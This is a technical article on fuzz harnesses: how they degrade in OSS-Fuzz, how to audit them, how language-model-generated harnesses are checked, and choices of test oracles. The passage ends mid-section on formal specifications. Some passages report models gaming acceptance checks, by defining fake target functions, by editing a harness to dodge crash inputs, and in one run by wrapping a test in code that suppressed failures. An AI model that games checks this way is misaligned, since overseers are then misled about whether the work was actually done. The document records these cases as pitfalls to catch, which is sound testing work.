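A harness that suits a program today may not suit it after a year of changes. In *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation*, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) collected eight years of data on 510 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz. They analysed the 342 projects with enough data, which had 9,609 harness versions in total.

On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated a harness, and the number of bugs found per changed line of code stayed fairly steady after an initial burst. But about 5% of fuzz targets, the individual entry points in a harness, lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. These results leave out harnesses that had stopped building. Across the 342 projects, 18% of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds, so the averages are too optimistic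 for a project whose maintainers don't check that the fuzzers still run.

It is harder to determine how many bugs fuzzing misses because of low coverage. In an earlier version of the study, Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2025) found one bug for every 3,985 changed lines in projects with more than 35% coverage, and one for every 14,474 in the others. But the two groups contain different projects, so raising a project's coverage might not bring the same gain. The final version compares each harness a week before and a week after an update. The rate of bug finding rose significantly after the update, while coverage barely changed.

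The final version also reports a strong correlation (0.65) between how often projects update their harnesses and how many bugs the fuzzers find. It divides both quantities by the number of changed lines, which can make unrelated quantities correlate, so the comparison before and after updates is better evidence.

Coverage is still worth monitoring. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. Fuzzers found many of the bugs soon after a project enrolled, and they were more likely to find later ones when coverage had changed, whether up or down.

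Görz and colleagues also investigated 322 cases, mostly large drops in coverage, to find their causes.

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Coverage errors, with few saved inputs or a sudden loss of them | 158 |
| Changes to the project's code or its harness | 71 |
| External libraries added to the coverage report | 47 |
| Some fuzz targets no longer built | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

Only 33 of these cases clearly fit the usual idea of a program outgrowing its harness. In 29, developers had added features that the fuzzers didn't reach. In the other four, they had made the program stricter about its input. For example, after one such change, the communications library open62541 stopped processing input when it received a certain type of message. Many of the fuzzer's saved inputs contained such a message early on, so the library no longer processed the interesting parts after it. In another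 12 cases, people reduced coverage by mistake while updating the harness.

The data-transfer program curl was fuzzed ineffectively for about a year from late 2022, because OpenSSL, which its fuzzing setup needed, no longer built. Some fuzz targets disappeared, but others kept working, so the overall build didn't fail and the developers didn't notice. Görz and colleagues have since changed Fuzz Introspector, OSS-Fuzz's companion tool, to warn when a fuzz target disappears or coverage drops by more than 5% from its highest point in the past 30 days. By the end of July 2025, 38 of 179 projects had at least one alert, and 37 fuzz targets were missing. These warnings can't reveal an input that the harness has never allowed.

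### Why high coverage is not enough

A GitHub researcher describes a web-server function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by 4,312 minus a padding value that the client chooses. A padding of exactly 4,312 crashes the server with a division by zero, but any other value covers the same line without crashing. If the padding is a 32-bit number and the fuzzer picks it at random, each attempt has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting 4,312.

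The researcher proposes measuring value coverage, the range of values that a variable has taken. The tester adds code that sends different ranges of the variable down different branches. The fuzzer then keeps any input that reaches a new range, just as it keeps inputs that reach new code. This is practical only for a few variables, ideally those that an outsider controls and the program uses in risky operations. The choice of ranges also matters. If one range runs from 4,000 to 5,000, a padding of 4,500 covers it but leaves the crash undiscovered.

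Coverage guidance can even make a fuzzer discard an input that could lead it to a bug. In an example from Ormandy, two commands reach the same function, which fills a 128-byte buffer. One command lets the user choose how many bytes to write, and the other always writes 128. If the fuzzer already has an input for the second command, an input for the first reaches no new code, so the fuzzer drops it, even though only the first command can overflow the buffer.

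The coverage percentage can mislead. The total in OSS-Fuzz reports usually leaves out code that no fuzz target can reach, because the compiler removes it, so a component that no harness calls may be missing from the report instead of appearing as uncovered. Görz and colleagues also describe how a single valid sample file might cover 80% of a program while an integrity check rejects every altered copy. The fuzzer would then be testing almost nothing new despite the high coverage.

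GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% code coverage before trying other improvements. Only about a third of the projects in the study by Görz and colleagues exceeded 50%, so most could still gain a lot from ordinary coverage work. But the harness above reaches 100% coverage of `fee` without ever testing a refund.

### Auditing a harness

The following audit draws on these cases and on recommendations from GitHub, Ormandy, and Görz and colleagues. It needs repeating when the program gains a major feature or changes how it reads input.

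1. Compare the code that the fuzzers reach with the attack surface, meaning all the code that an outsider's data can reach. Begin with the finished application and trace each kind of file, message or request through it, including into external libraries. Then look at the coverage of each fuzzer separately. For Evince, this would have led to DjVuLibre. In the shop, it would show whether the refund system calls `fee`.

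2. List every input that the harness rejects or can't produce, and ask why. Look for length limits, early returns, unsigned numbers, built-in values and remainders such as `% 201`. If the real program has the same limit, check that it applies wherever outside data can enter. If the limit exists only to make fuzzing faster, record it as a gap and consider another way to test those inputs. To check a suspected gap, the tester can temporarily make `fee` crash on any negative total and run the fuzzer. With the harness above, it would find nothing.

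3. Vary the configuration and the order of calls. Try the options that users rarely choose, and write files as well as reading them. Use objects after decoding them, as Ormandy recommended for NSS. Some programs also choose different code for different processors. In the data library Apache Arrow, Görz and colleagues found such variants that the fuzzers never ran. GitHub suggests simulating failures too, such as a lack of memory or an interrupted download.

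4. Compare the fuzzer's inputs with real ones. Collect files or records from actual use and from old bug reports, and check whether the harness could have produced them. The shop's order history would reveal the refund of −120 immediately. Real data is less helpful against attackers, since a collection of ordinary certificates would probably not have included a signature of more than 2,048 bytes. For those inputs, the tester has to look at the limits in the code and try values just beyond them.

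## Having a language model write a fuzz harness, and checking it

A language model can write a harness in a few minutes, so a tool can produce one for nearly every function in a library. Most tools accept a harness if it compiles, runs briefly without crashing and raises coverage. A harness can pass these checks without reaching the function it is meant to test, or pass them and crash later because it misuses the library.

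### The usual pipeline

In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the steps that most generators share. The tool chooses a target function and collects its definition, the header file that declares the library's functions and types, and perhaps some code that calls the target. The model drafts a harness, and the tool compiles it and returns any errors to the model for repair. The tool then runs the harness for 30 to 60 seconds and accepts it if it calls the target, doesn't crash and raises coverage.

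Examples of code that calls the target function help the model most. Four models wrote acceptable harnesses for 42 to 50 of 85 functions when given only the target's declaration, and for 57 to 67 when given the header file and examples of calls.

Each acceptance signal has a gap. Some models passed the call check by writing a fake version of the target function inside the harness and calling that. Given only the function's declaration, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 61 harnesses that passed the usual checks, but 24 of them contained such fakes. Yang and colleagues now reject any harness that defines a function with the target's name. That check would miss a fake helper with another name. For example, one model lacked information on how to set up the buffer needed by a DNS parser in the name server BIND, so it invented a function called `create_buffer_mock`.

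The brief run removes harnesses that break immediately, but it also removes any harness that finds a real bug in its first minute. If the tool asks the model to repair the harness after a crash, the model may change it to avoid the input that caused the crash. Test generators that keep only passing tests likewise discard tests that reveal faults.

A harness can increase coverage by running setup code without ever reaching the target function. Yang and colleagues built an improved generator, HarnessAgent, first released in December 2025. In one-hour trials, 75% of its harnesses increased the target's coverage, while 12.5% never reached the target. For each generator tested, 5% to 10% of the harnesses crashed, and Yang and colleagues traced these crashes to faulty harnesses rather than bugs in the functions under test.

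None of these signals would reveal that a harness leaves out a kind of input. The harness in the previous section turns each byte into a total between 0 and 200, so it can never test a refund. A generator would still accept it, because it calls `fee`, doesn't crash and covers both outcomes.

### What OSS-Fuzz-Gen has found

Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen generates harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz. In 2023, Google had a model draft harnesses and fix compilation errors. Later, the model also corrected mistakes that appeared when a harness ran and judged the cause of each crash. According to Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), by November 2024 the tool had added coverage in 272 C and C++ projects and found 26 vulnerabilities. One of them, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades.

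Another fault was in the cJSON library, in a function that a human-written harness had already fuzzed without triggering the fault. Google points out that the same code can behave differently under different flags and configurations, so a new harness may be worthwhile even for code that fuzzers already cover.

The coverage gains need careful interpretation. The largest was in the deep-learning library oneDNN, where coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. According to the tool's own page, the existing harnesses had compiled in only 210 lines of the project, so most of the newly covered lines were not in the old coverage report.

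In October 2025 that page listed 30 bugs, and Google says the harnesses OSS-Fuzz already had could not reach any of them. The newest models listed on the page were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, so it may not reflect how Google uses the tool today.

### False crashes

A false crash is one that the harness causes by misusing the library. In an example from Google, a harness for Snappy, a compression library, passed the library pointers to memory that the harness had already freed. AddressSanitizer reported a use of freed memory, and the trace ended in Snappy's code, as it would for a real vulnerability. A model given the crash report and the source code correctly identified the harness as the cause.

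Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 real projects and found 15 bugs and 43 false crashes. Some harnesses called internal functions before the library was in the right state. Others freed memory that the library still owned, or passed impossible arguments, such as a wrong buffer size. In the network library libpcap, all nine crashes were false.

Published rates of false crashes vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *CKGFuzzer* (2024) and *FuzzAgent* (2026) describe harness generators of the same names, and *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) describes PromptFuzz. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents QuartetFuzz, which checks a harness before the main fuzzing run.

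| Tool | False crashes | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| CKGFuzzer | 168 of 199 (84%) | All distinct crashes, with unclear cases treated as misuse |
| HarnessAgent | 43 of 58 (74%) | Crashes in 11 real projects |
| FuzzAgent | 26 of 128 (20%) | Crashes that the tool had already judged to be library bugs |
| PromptFuzz | 6 of 44 (14%) | All distinct crashes, but with 8 "robustness" cases not counted as false |
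| QuartetFuzz | 2 of 42 (5%) | Reports sent to maintainers, 11 of them still unanswered |

In PromptFuzz's eight robustness cases, a library call failed and returned a null pointer, which the harness passed to the next call. Counting these as false would raise the false-positive rate from 14% to 32%. *FuzzAgent* reports a rate of 94% for PromptFuzz in its own comparison.

Maintainers bear much of the burden of faulty harnesses. Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-written harnesses. More than half never replied, and 10% refused. The main concern was that earlier automated tools had sent convincing reports that were actually caused by faulty harnesses.

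GitHub offers a fuzzing workflow built on Taskflow Agent, its open-source framework for security research, which was introduced in *Community-powered security with AI*. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), a GitHub researcher explained that in the related code-auditing workflows, a person checks every finding before it goes to a maintainer, and each report includes a working demonstration. The same practices would suit crashes from generated harnesses.

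### The four conditions in QuartetFuzz

Sheng and colleagues set out four conditions that a correct harness must meet. The first is that the harness adds no faults of its own. Let H be the harness and b₁, …, bₙ a series of inputs that the fuzzer sends to it in one process. T(b) is the list of library calls, with their arguments, that the harness makes on input b. The operation "direct" repeats those calls in a fresh process without any harness code. The condition is then

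∀ b₁, …, bₙ: (∀ i: ¬crash₁(direct(T(bᵢ)))) ⇒ ¬crash₂(H(b₁); …; H(bₙ))

Here crash₁ means an AddressSanitizer error, and crash₂ means either such an error or a memory leak, which a second sanitizer detects at the end of the run. In words, the harness must not crash or leak when it makes library calls that are harmless by themselves.

If a harness for `fee` reads four bytes as the total without checking that the input has four bytes, AddressSanitizer will report a read past the end of a one-byte input. Repeating the call to `fee` with the same total causes no error, so the fault lies in the harness. The formula misses faults that the harness passes on through an argument, such as a wrong buffer length, because the repeated call crashes too. The researchers use separate checks for those faults.

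The second condition is that the harness follows the library's call protocol, the rules about what a program must do before and after calling each function. For a function f, deps(f) contains the related operations, such as setup and cleanup, and L(f) contains the permitted sequences of them:

∀ bᵢ, ∀ f ∈ calls(T(bᵢ)): T(bᵢ)|deps(f) ∈ L(f)

The vertical bar means "keep only the calls in". If `fee` needed a call to `load_rates` first, a harness that skipped it would break this condition even if nothing crashed. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a complete L(f) for most functions.

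The third condition is that a harness that uses only the library's public functions and follows the protocol must be able to reproduce any crash at the same place. Otherwise, the original harness may have bypassed a check that protects the internal code in real use.

The fourth condition is that the functions that receive the fuzzer's data must lead to code worth testing. QuartetFuzz scores each candidate by counting pointer and memory operations in the functions it can reach, giving less weight to more distant functions. A C version of `fee` has no such operations and would score zero. The tool looks for memory errors, so a wrong shipping fee is outside its scope.

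A harness that returns immediately without calling the library satisfies both formulas, because the formulas define correct use and don't measure how thoroughly a harness tests the library. QuartetFuzz therefore also has to run the harness and check which code it reaches.

### The reach and run probes

One model-driven agent studies the protocol before another agent writes the harness. The first agent reads the public header, two or three pieces of production code that call the function, the functions it calls in turn, and the tests. It records each rule with the file and line that support it. The second agent gets the harness to compile and then tries to break it.

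The agent works from 16 detailed checks that approximate the first two conditions. It picks the ones its harness seems most likely to fail and writes an input to expose each failure. For example, it might send an input that is too short, or send two different inputs in a row to see whether anything is left over from the first. Twelve of the checks can be tested with inputs like these. The agent judges the other four by reading the code or consulting the call graph, which shows which functions call which.

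A reach probe runs the harness in a debugger with a breakpoint at the target function, and reports whether execution reached it and which functions ran. A run probe uses libFuzzer and the sanitizers to look for crashes and leaks. If a crash occurs, the agent decides whether the harness or the library is at fault. A harness that passes the probes gets a ten-minute fuzzing run. It is finished only if it has reached its entry function and achieved some coverage, and the agent considers it ready.

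The researchers tested the system on 100 functions that already had good human-written harnesses, which they hid from the model. They counted a generated harness as working if it built and covered any code.

| Version | Working harnesses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Complete QuartetFuzz | 96 |
| Without probes | 84 |
| Without the protocol study | 83 |
| Best result from a checklist in the prompt, with repairs | 79 |
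| Adapted OSS-Fuzz-Gen with the same model | 64 |

Removing the probes lost 12 harnesses, all of which compiled and ran but never reached their target. A breakpoint would have shown this in seconds. The checklist result suggests that telling a model the conditions is less effective than testing whether its harness meets them, although the checklist version also lacked other tools.

### Faults in harnesses already in use

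Sheng and colleagues also applied the first two conditions to 586 production harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects. They found 53 violations, of which maintainers confirmed 45 and fixed 35. The true number may be higher, because the agent dropped a case if it couldn't repair the harness within five attempts without losing coverage. The paper gives no figure for violations that the agent missed.

One of the faulty harnesses, for the font library HarfBuzz, read the memory address of a pointer instead of the fuzzer's input, so the fuzzer's changes had no effect on what the harness tested. Correcting a single character increased line coverage 29-fold.

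A harness that misuses a library can hide real bugs as well as produce false crashes. One harness for OpenSSL called the library's functions in the wrong order. Once the researchers corrected the order, it exposed an error, more than 25 years old, that made the DES cipher code read past the end of a buffer. A harness for the HTML tool Tidy had omitted a required call, and adding it exposed a memory leak.

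The researchers then generated 115 new harnesses for 23 projects. Early runs produced 81 crashes. The agent attributed 44 to the harnesses and repaired them, and the researchers reported the other 37. Adding better starting inputs for four of the projects led to five more reports. Of the 42 reports, maintainers fixed or confirmed 29, rejected 2, and had not yet answered the other 11.

The researchers say their checks intercepted 58 false crashes. These are the 44 from the new harnesses and another 14 from the production harnesses. More than half of the new harnesses' crashes were therefore false before the agent sorted them, compared with 5% of the reports that maintainers saw.

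Sending fewer false reports is useful, but the 5% figure doesn't show whether the agent dismissed any real bugs. The maintainers never saw the 44 crashes, and the researchers report no separate review of them. For *CKGFuzzer*, people reviewed a random tenth of the crashes that the tool had attributed to misuse and agreed with every classification. Adding a similar review to any pipeline that lets a model dismiss crashes would take little work.

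### When obeying the rules hides a bug

A harness that breaks the library's rules wastes people's time with false crashes. *SAFuzz* (2026) says that OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses often crash because of incorrect input constraints, and that a later tool, FalseCrashReducer, addresses this by building constraints into the harness. Correct constraints remove false crashes, but constraints that are too strict also remove valid inputs. Even a harness that follows every documented rule may leave out inputs that real callers or attackers send.

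Sherman and Nagy's *No Harness, No Problem* presents OGHarn, which generates fuzz harnesses without a language model. It assembles function calls from a library's header files, runs each candidate harness on a few correct and malformed sample files, and keeps those that compile, don't crash and respond differently to different files. On 20 libraries, it found 41 bugs, all of which developers confirmed, and produced no false crashes.

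Part of that success comes from caution. OGHarn discards any candidate harness that crashes on a sample file, even though the crash could be a real bug triggered by a malformed file. Its harnesses also stop as soon as a library call reports an error, so they never test what happens when a program continues after one. One harness for the text-matching library PCRE2 always passed a string length of one, which is valid but leaves most of the function untested.

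OGHarn found a bug in the geometry library GEOS by breaking a function's input rule. The function expects two strings of nine characters each, but it checked the length of only the second, so it crashed when OGHarn supplied longer strings. The developers fixed the bug. A harness that enforced the nine-character rule would never have found it.

Learning the protocol from a library's own headers and callers carries the same risk. Suppose the agent reads the shop's checkout code to learn how it calls `fee`, and totals there are always positive. The agent might record "total must not be negative" as a rule, citing the correct file and line, and write a harness that rejects negative totals. The harness would then contain the designer's assumption, and the refund system's −120 would never reach the function.

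Sheng and colleagues partly address this with citations that let a reviewer see where each rule came from, and with an agent that reads the function's code as well as its callers. In the text library ICU, the agent's notes on how an object is created and destroyed led to a harness that exposed a real use of freed memory. Some probes also deliberately send invalid parameters. But a citation can show only that a caller follows a rule, not that every caller must. The researchers call their conditions a starting definition and describe the protocol as only partly knowable.

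A harness should obey rules about how the calling program must behave, such as calling `load_rates` first. It should test expectations about data, such as totals being positive, unless something reliably enforces them before the data arrives. If the documentation did forbid negative totals and `fee` crashed on one, the function's author could fairly call that a false crash. The shop would still have a real problem, because its refund system sends negative totals.

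### Whether models leave out particular inputs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the input values that model-written harnesses can produce with those that real callers send. The closest evidence is Sheng and colleagues' comparison of QuartetFuzz with human-written harnesses on 100 functions.

The human-written and generated harnesses had the same average line coverage, 17.7%, but they covered different things. HarfBuzz has a function that reduces a font to the characters a document needs. The human-written harness tried many combinations of what to keep and remove, while the generated one made a single pass with the setting "keep everything". In the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, the human-written harness tested nine decompression methods, and the generated one tested all but the rarest of them.

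Human-written harnesses also left out things that the generated ones tested. For a tool that reads WebAssembly programs, the human-written harness used only the default options, while the generated one varied every feature flag and covered 8 percentage points more of the code. The generated harness had clearly higher line coverage for 17 of the 100 functions and clearly lower coverage for 11.

Newer models may do better. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that the security company's engineers asked an OpenAI model only to find a certain class of bug in the compression library zlib, and the model wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points. It also compiled variants of zlib that enable code hidden in the normal build. Its most successful harness found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as the program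 writes it, which the existing OSS-Fuzz harness did not simulate.

The same model set aside a crash that required a missing callback function, because it considered this extremely unlikely in practice. Trail of Bits praises the decision, which was probably right. But the decision depended on the model's view of how people use zlib, so someone who knows the callers should be able to review it. One successful campaign also can't show which inputs the harnesses left out.

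### Accepting a generated harness

The checks below combine the practices described above, but no study has tested them as a set.

| Check | How to do it | Revise the harness if |
|---|---|---|
| It calls the real function | Look for functions defined in the harness, then run it with a breakpoint at the target | It uses a fake, or execution never reaches the target |
| The fuzzer controls the input | Send two different inputs and compare the arguments that the target receives | The arguments stay the same |
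| It adds no faults | With sanitizers on, send empty, short and very long inputs, and several in a row | The harness itself crashes or leaks |
| It follows the call protocol | Ask the model for the file and line behind each rule, and read them | A rule has no source or describes only one caller's habit |
| It doesn't exclude real inputs | List every value it rejects or can't produce, and find out what enforces each limit in real use | Nothing does |
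| It tries enough options | Compare its settings and calls with the documentation, real callers and any existing harness | It uses one configuration where users have several |

For `fee`, the fifth check matters most. The harness can't produce a negative total, and nothing in the shop prevents one, so the tester should widen the range to include −120.

When an accepted harness crashes, the tester should try to reproduce the crash in a small program that uses only public functions and follows the protocol. If the program reproduces it, a person should review the result before reporting it. If not, the bug is probably in the harness, but the tester should keep the input and record why. *FuzzAgent* describes 12 crashes that its agent wrongly attributed to the library because it had missed a documented rule. A model can also wrongly attribute a library bug to the harness, so someone should regularly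 examine a sample of the crashes it has dismissed.

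## Choosing an oracle that does not come from the code

A harness that reports only crashes can pass all the acceptance checks above and still miss the wrong fee at 100 euros. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,068 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz. They found that 64% had no oracle apart from crashes, and only 19% had one that tested the library's own behaviour.

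The safest oracle for catching a wrong answer is an expected value that someone has worked out from the specification, such as `fee(100) == 0`. Working out each value takes effort, so this approach covers few inputs. Another implementation, a relation between outputs, a general property or a formal specification can check the outputs for thousands of inputs without anyone working out each answer, but any of these can repeat the code's mistakes.

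### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same inputs and reports any difference between their outputs. It can catch a mistake that only one makes, but not one they share. A difference also doesn't show which implementation is wrong, so someone has to check the specification.

Suppose a programmer who knows the shop's rule, but hasn't seen the code, writes a second version:

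```
def fee_from_rule(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The two functions disagree only at exactly 100.00 euros. If the tester draws totals at random, in whole cents from 0 to 200 euros, there are 20,001 equally likely values. The probability that 10,000 draws include 100.00 is

1 − (1 − 1/20,001)^10,000 ≈ 0.39

The comparison would miss the fault about three times in five, even though the second version is correct. Raising the probability of finding it to 95% would take about 60,000 draws. A tester who tries just 99.99, 100.00 and 100.01 will find it. However many inputs are used, the comparison can't show whether refunds are handled correctly, because both functions charge 5 euros on a total of −120.

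Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger use of a second implementation. In early 2026, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch. The agents worked well in parallel while they had hundreds of separate tests to fix, but they got stuck on the Linux kernel, which is one enormous program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

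Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as a "known-good compiler oracle". A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

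The finished compiler is about 100,000 lines long and can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It still relies partly on GCC, which it calls for part of the startup code on x86 processors. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker.

In this set-up, GCC helped to locate faults, but the pass criterion was whether the kernel worked. That is a weak oracle for a compiler because a kernel can start and run even when some of its code is compiled wrongly. The new compiler also passed 99% of most standard compiler test suites but still had basic faults.

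Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools for testing compilers, found some of the bugs with randomly generated C programs. One of the group's generators, YARPGen, computes what each program should print. The other, Csmith, doesn't, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compare the results. In a test posted by someone else, Claude's compiler got 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs wrong.

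Regehr ran YARPGen, cut each failing program down to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 more programs from each generator revealed no further wrong results. Nearly all 11 bugs involved confusing signed with unsigned numbers or mixing up number sizes. In one case, the compiler mishandled dividing 3,357,492,005 by 3. The first number fits in an unsigned 32-bit integer but not in a signed one. Regehr compares such bugs to the mistakes of someone who hasn't read the C standard closely, and expects more remain in parts of the language the generators don't use.

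Established compilers can be wrong too. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) introduced Csmith in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* and used it to report more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

Differential testing works only on inputs that have one right answer. The C standard leaves the behaviour of some programs undefined, so two correct compilers may treat them differently. Regehr once gave Codex such a program by accident. Codex went badly wrong trying to "fix" the compiler, and Regehr discarded the work.

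### Metamorphic relations

For some programs, no second implementation exists and nobody can easily work out the right output. A tester may still know how the output should change when the input changes. A statement of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define it for a function f from inputs X to outputs Y as a set

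R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2

A correct f must satisfy the relation R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)). The tester chooses one or more source inputs, derives follow-up inputs from them, runs the program on all of them and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. In the survey's example, the program labels the mood of a sentence. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, and the tester can check this without deciding what the label should be.

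A natural relation for the shipping fee is that a larger total never pays a higher fee:

x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ fee(x₁) ≥ fee(x₂)

This property follows from the shop's rule, and checking it would catch the mistake of writing `<` instead of `>`. But the faulty function also satisfies it, because it charges 5 euros for totals up to and including 100 and nothing above that, so the fee never rises as the total increases. A tester could check every possible pair of totals without finding the fault.

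A relation between two functions can work better as an oracle. Suppose the shop's website has a function `missing(total)`, which calculates how much more a customer must spend to get free shipping. The fee should be 0 exactly when `missing` returns 0. If the programmer of `missing` understood the rule correctly, `missing` returns 0 for an order of 100 euros but `fee` charges 5 euros, so the relation fails.

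*MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea for Java. The tool looks for pairs of methods that have similar names and data types, call each other or use the same stored data. It then uses a model to generate a relation between them. For example, decrypting an encrypted text should return the original. If only the encryption method ignores the user's key and uses a default one, this check fails. If both methods use the default key, the check passes and misses a serious security fault.

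With the best of four models, the tool produced at least one valid test for 98 of 100 methods. A test counted as valid if it had the right form and passed on the latest version of the code, which is a weak standard. Two people therefore examined one test per method by hand. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and found 3 too specialised to assess. Some of the incorrect relations held for ordinary inputs but not unusual ones.

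Xu and colleagues also tried the tool on 50 real bugs. It exposed 22, even though the model read the faulty method. Just asking the same model for metamorphic tests exposed 7. This suggests that a model can find a fault in one method by comparing it with another. However, the selection favoured the tool, because developers had already exposed each bug with a metamorphic test. Many of the bugs the tool missed involved specialised business rules that a single method's code doesn't reveal.

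The choice of inputs also mattered. The tool normally applies each relation to about ten further inputs, including boundary values. Without these extra inputs, it found only 13 of the 22 bugs.

To reduce false alarms, the tool also runs each relation on a mutant. It keeps the relation if more of the inputs pass on the current code than on the mutant, or if all of them pass on both. This lowered the share of false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5%, but the number of bugs found also fell, from 24 to 22. The shipping fee example shows how this filter can miss a bug. Suppose the tool checks the relation between `fee` and `missing` on ten totals, one of which is exactly 100. Nine pass on the faulty code and all ten pass on the `>=` mutant, which is the correct program, so the tool would discard the relation that reveals the fault.

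Qian and colleagues had three models write relations for ten widely used libraries and add them to existing fuzz harnesses. Two of the researchers judged 77% of the 3,475 relations applicable, with duplicates counted as failures. Among the distinct relations, the share was 81%.

Turning the relations into working harnesses was harder. Of 12,351 attempts, only half passed the checks. About 35% failed because the harness crashed in more than 0.01% of its runs, which the researchers took as a sign of false alarms. Like the crash filters described earlier, this rule can discard a correct relation if a real fault in the library breaks it often enough. With the random totals above, a relation that `fee` breaks only at 100.00 would fail in 0.005% of runs, so the filter would keep it. If `fee` mistakenly charged every order over 100 euros, the same relation would fail in about half the runs and the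 filter would discard it.

The remaining harnesses produced 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour runs, and 1,466 of these were failed assertions. The original harnesses had produced two. Qian and colleagues warn that some of the crashes may be false alarms.

It is easy to write a relation that sounds right but isn't. The researchers showed the models an example where adding an attribute to an XML element increases its attribute count by one, which holds only if the element doesn't already have an attribute with the same name. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies uncertainty about whether relations are correct as the lasting weakness of metamorphic testing, since testers usually guess them or collect them from other people or existing material. Mathematical optimisation is an exception because its theory supplies provable relations. For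 example, loosening a constraint can never raise the lowest achievable cost. If a program violates such a relation, something is wrong with the program or with the tester's stated assumptions about it.

### Property-based tests

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input in some range, and a framework generates inputs to try to break it. The rule can be a metamorphic relation, but it can also concern one output at a time. With Hypothesis, the usual framework for Python, part of the shop's rule looks like this:

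```
from hypothesis import example, given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=10_000, max_value=20_000))
@example(10_000)
def test_orders_from_100_euros_ship_free(cents):
    assert fee(cents / 100) == 0
```

The framework tries totals from 100 to 200 euros, in cents. The `@example` line makes it always try exactly 100 euros, where the faulty function fails.

The tester doesn't have to think of each input, but does have to choose the right range. Someone who read the rule as "more than 100 euros" would start the range at 10,001 and leave out the example. The test would then pass on the faulty function, and its assertion would look correct. A reviewer therefore needs to check the range as carefully as the assertion.

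Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave this job to an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. They ran it on 933 modules from 100 Python packages, including NumPy and pandas. The agent read each module's code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the code or the test was at fault, and it wrote a report if it decided the fault was in the code.

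The agent wrote 984 reports. The researchers had Claude score them, left out the lowest-scoring fifth and took a random sample of 50 from the rest. Two of the researchers judged 56% of the sample to be valid bugs, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for valid bugs runs from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers agreed only modestly before they discussed their verdicts, which shows how hard it is to judge a property of somebody else's library.

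The researchers estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug by assuming that 56% of all 984 reports are valid, as in the sample. But the sample didn't include the lowest-scoring reports. If none of those were valid, the overall share would be about 45% and the cost about $12. Both figures are low, but they leave out the time people spend checking reports. Stricter scoring helped with that, since 18 of the 21 reports to which Claude gave full marks were valid.

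One valid report concerned a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. These numbers should never be negative, but some were when the distribution's mean was very large. The agent took this requirement from mathematics, so its idea of the right answer didn't depend on NumPy's code. It proposed a poor fix, which was to replace negative results with zero. The researchers traced the fault to a loss of numerical precision and rewrote the calculation, and NumPy's maintainers accepted their version.

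Another report shows the opposite problem, in which an oracle based on general knowledge is independent of the code but can be wrong for the case at hand. The agent tested whether a function in the dateutil library always puts Easter on a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function was giving dates in the older Julian calendar. The agent's test also required Easter to fall in March or April, although Orthodox Easter can fall in May in the modern calendar.

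Models have improved at this task. Maaz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vikram and others in which only 41% of the property-based tests generated with the best model and prompt ran without error and passed. Those tests captured at most 21% of the properties in the documentation. The two studies measured different things, so one can't calculate the improvement from their figures.

*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) also describes a run in which the agent's test passed at first. The agent then reviewed the test and noticed that it had wrapped the whole test in code that suppressed any failure, as `test_swallows_failure` does. When it removed that code, the test failed and exposed a bug.

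### Formal specifications and proofs

A formal specification states the required behaviour in mathematical language. For the shipping fee, it could be

∀ t: (t ≥ 100 ⇒ fee(t) = 0) ∧ (t < 100 ⇒ fee(t) = 5)

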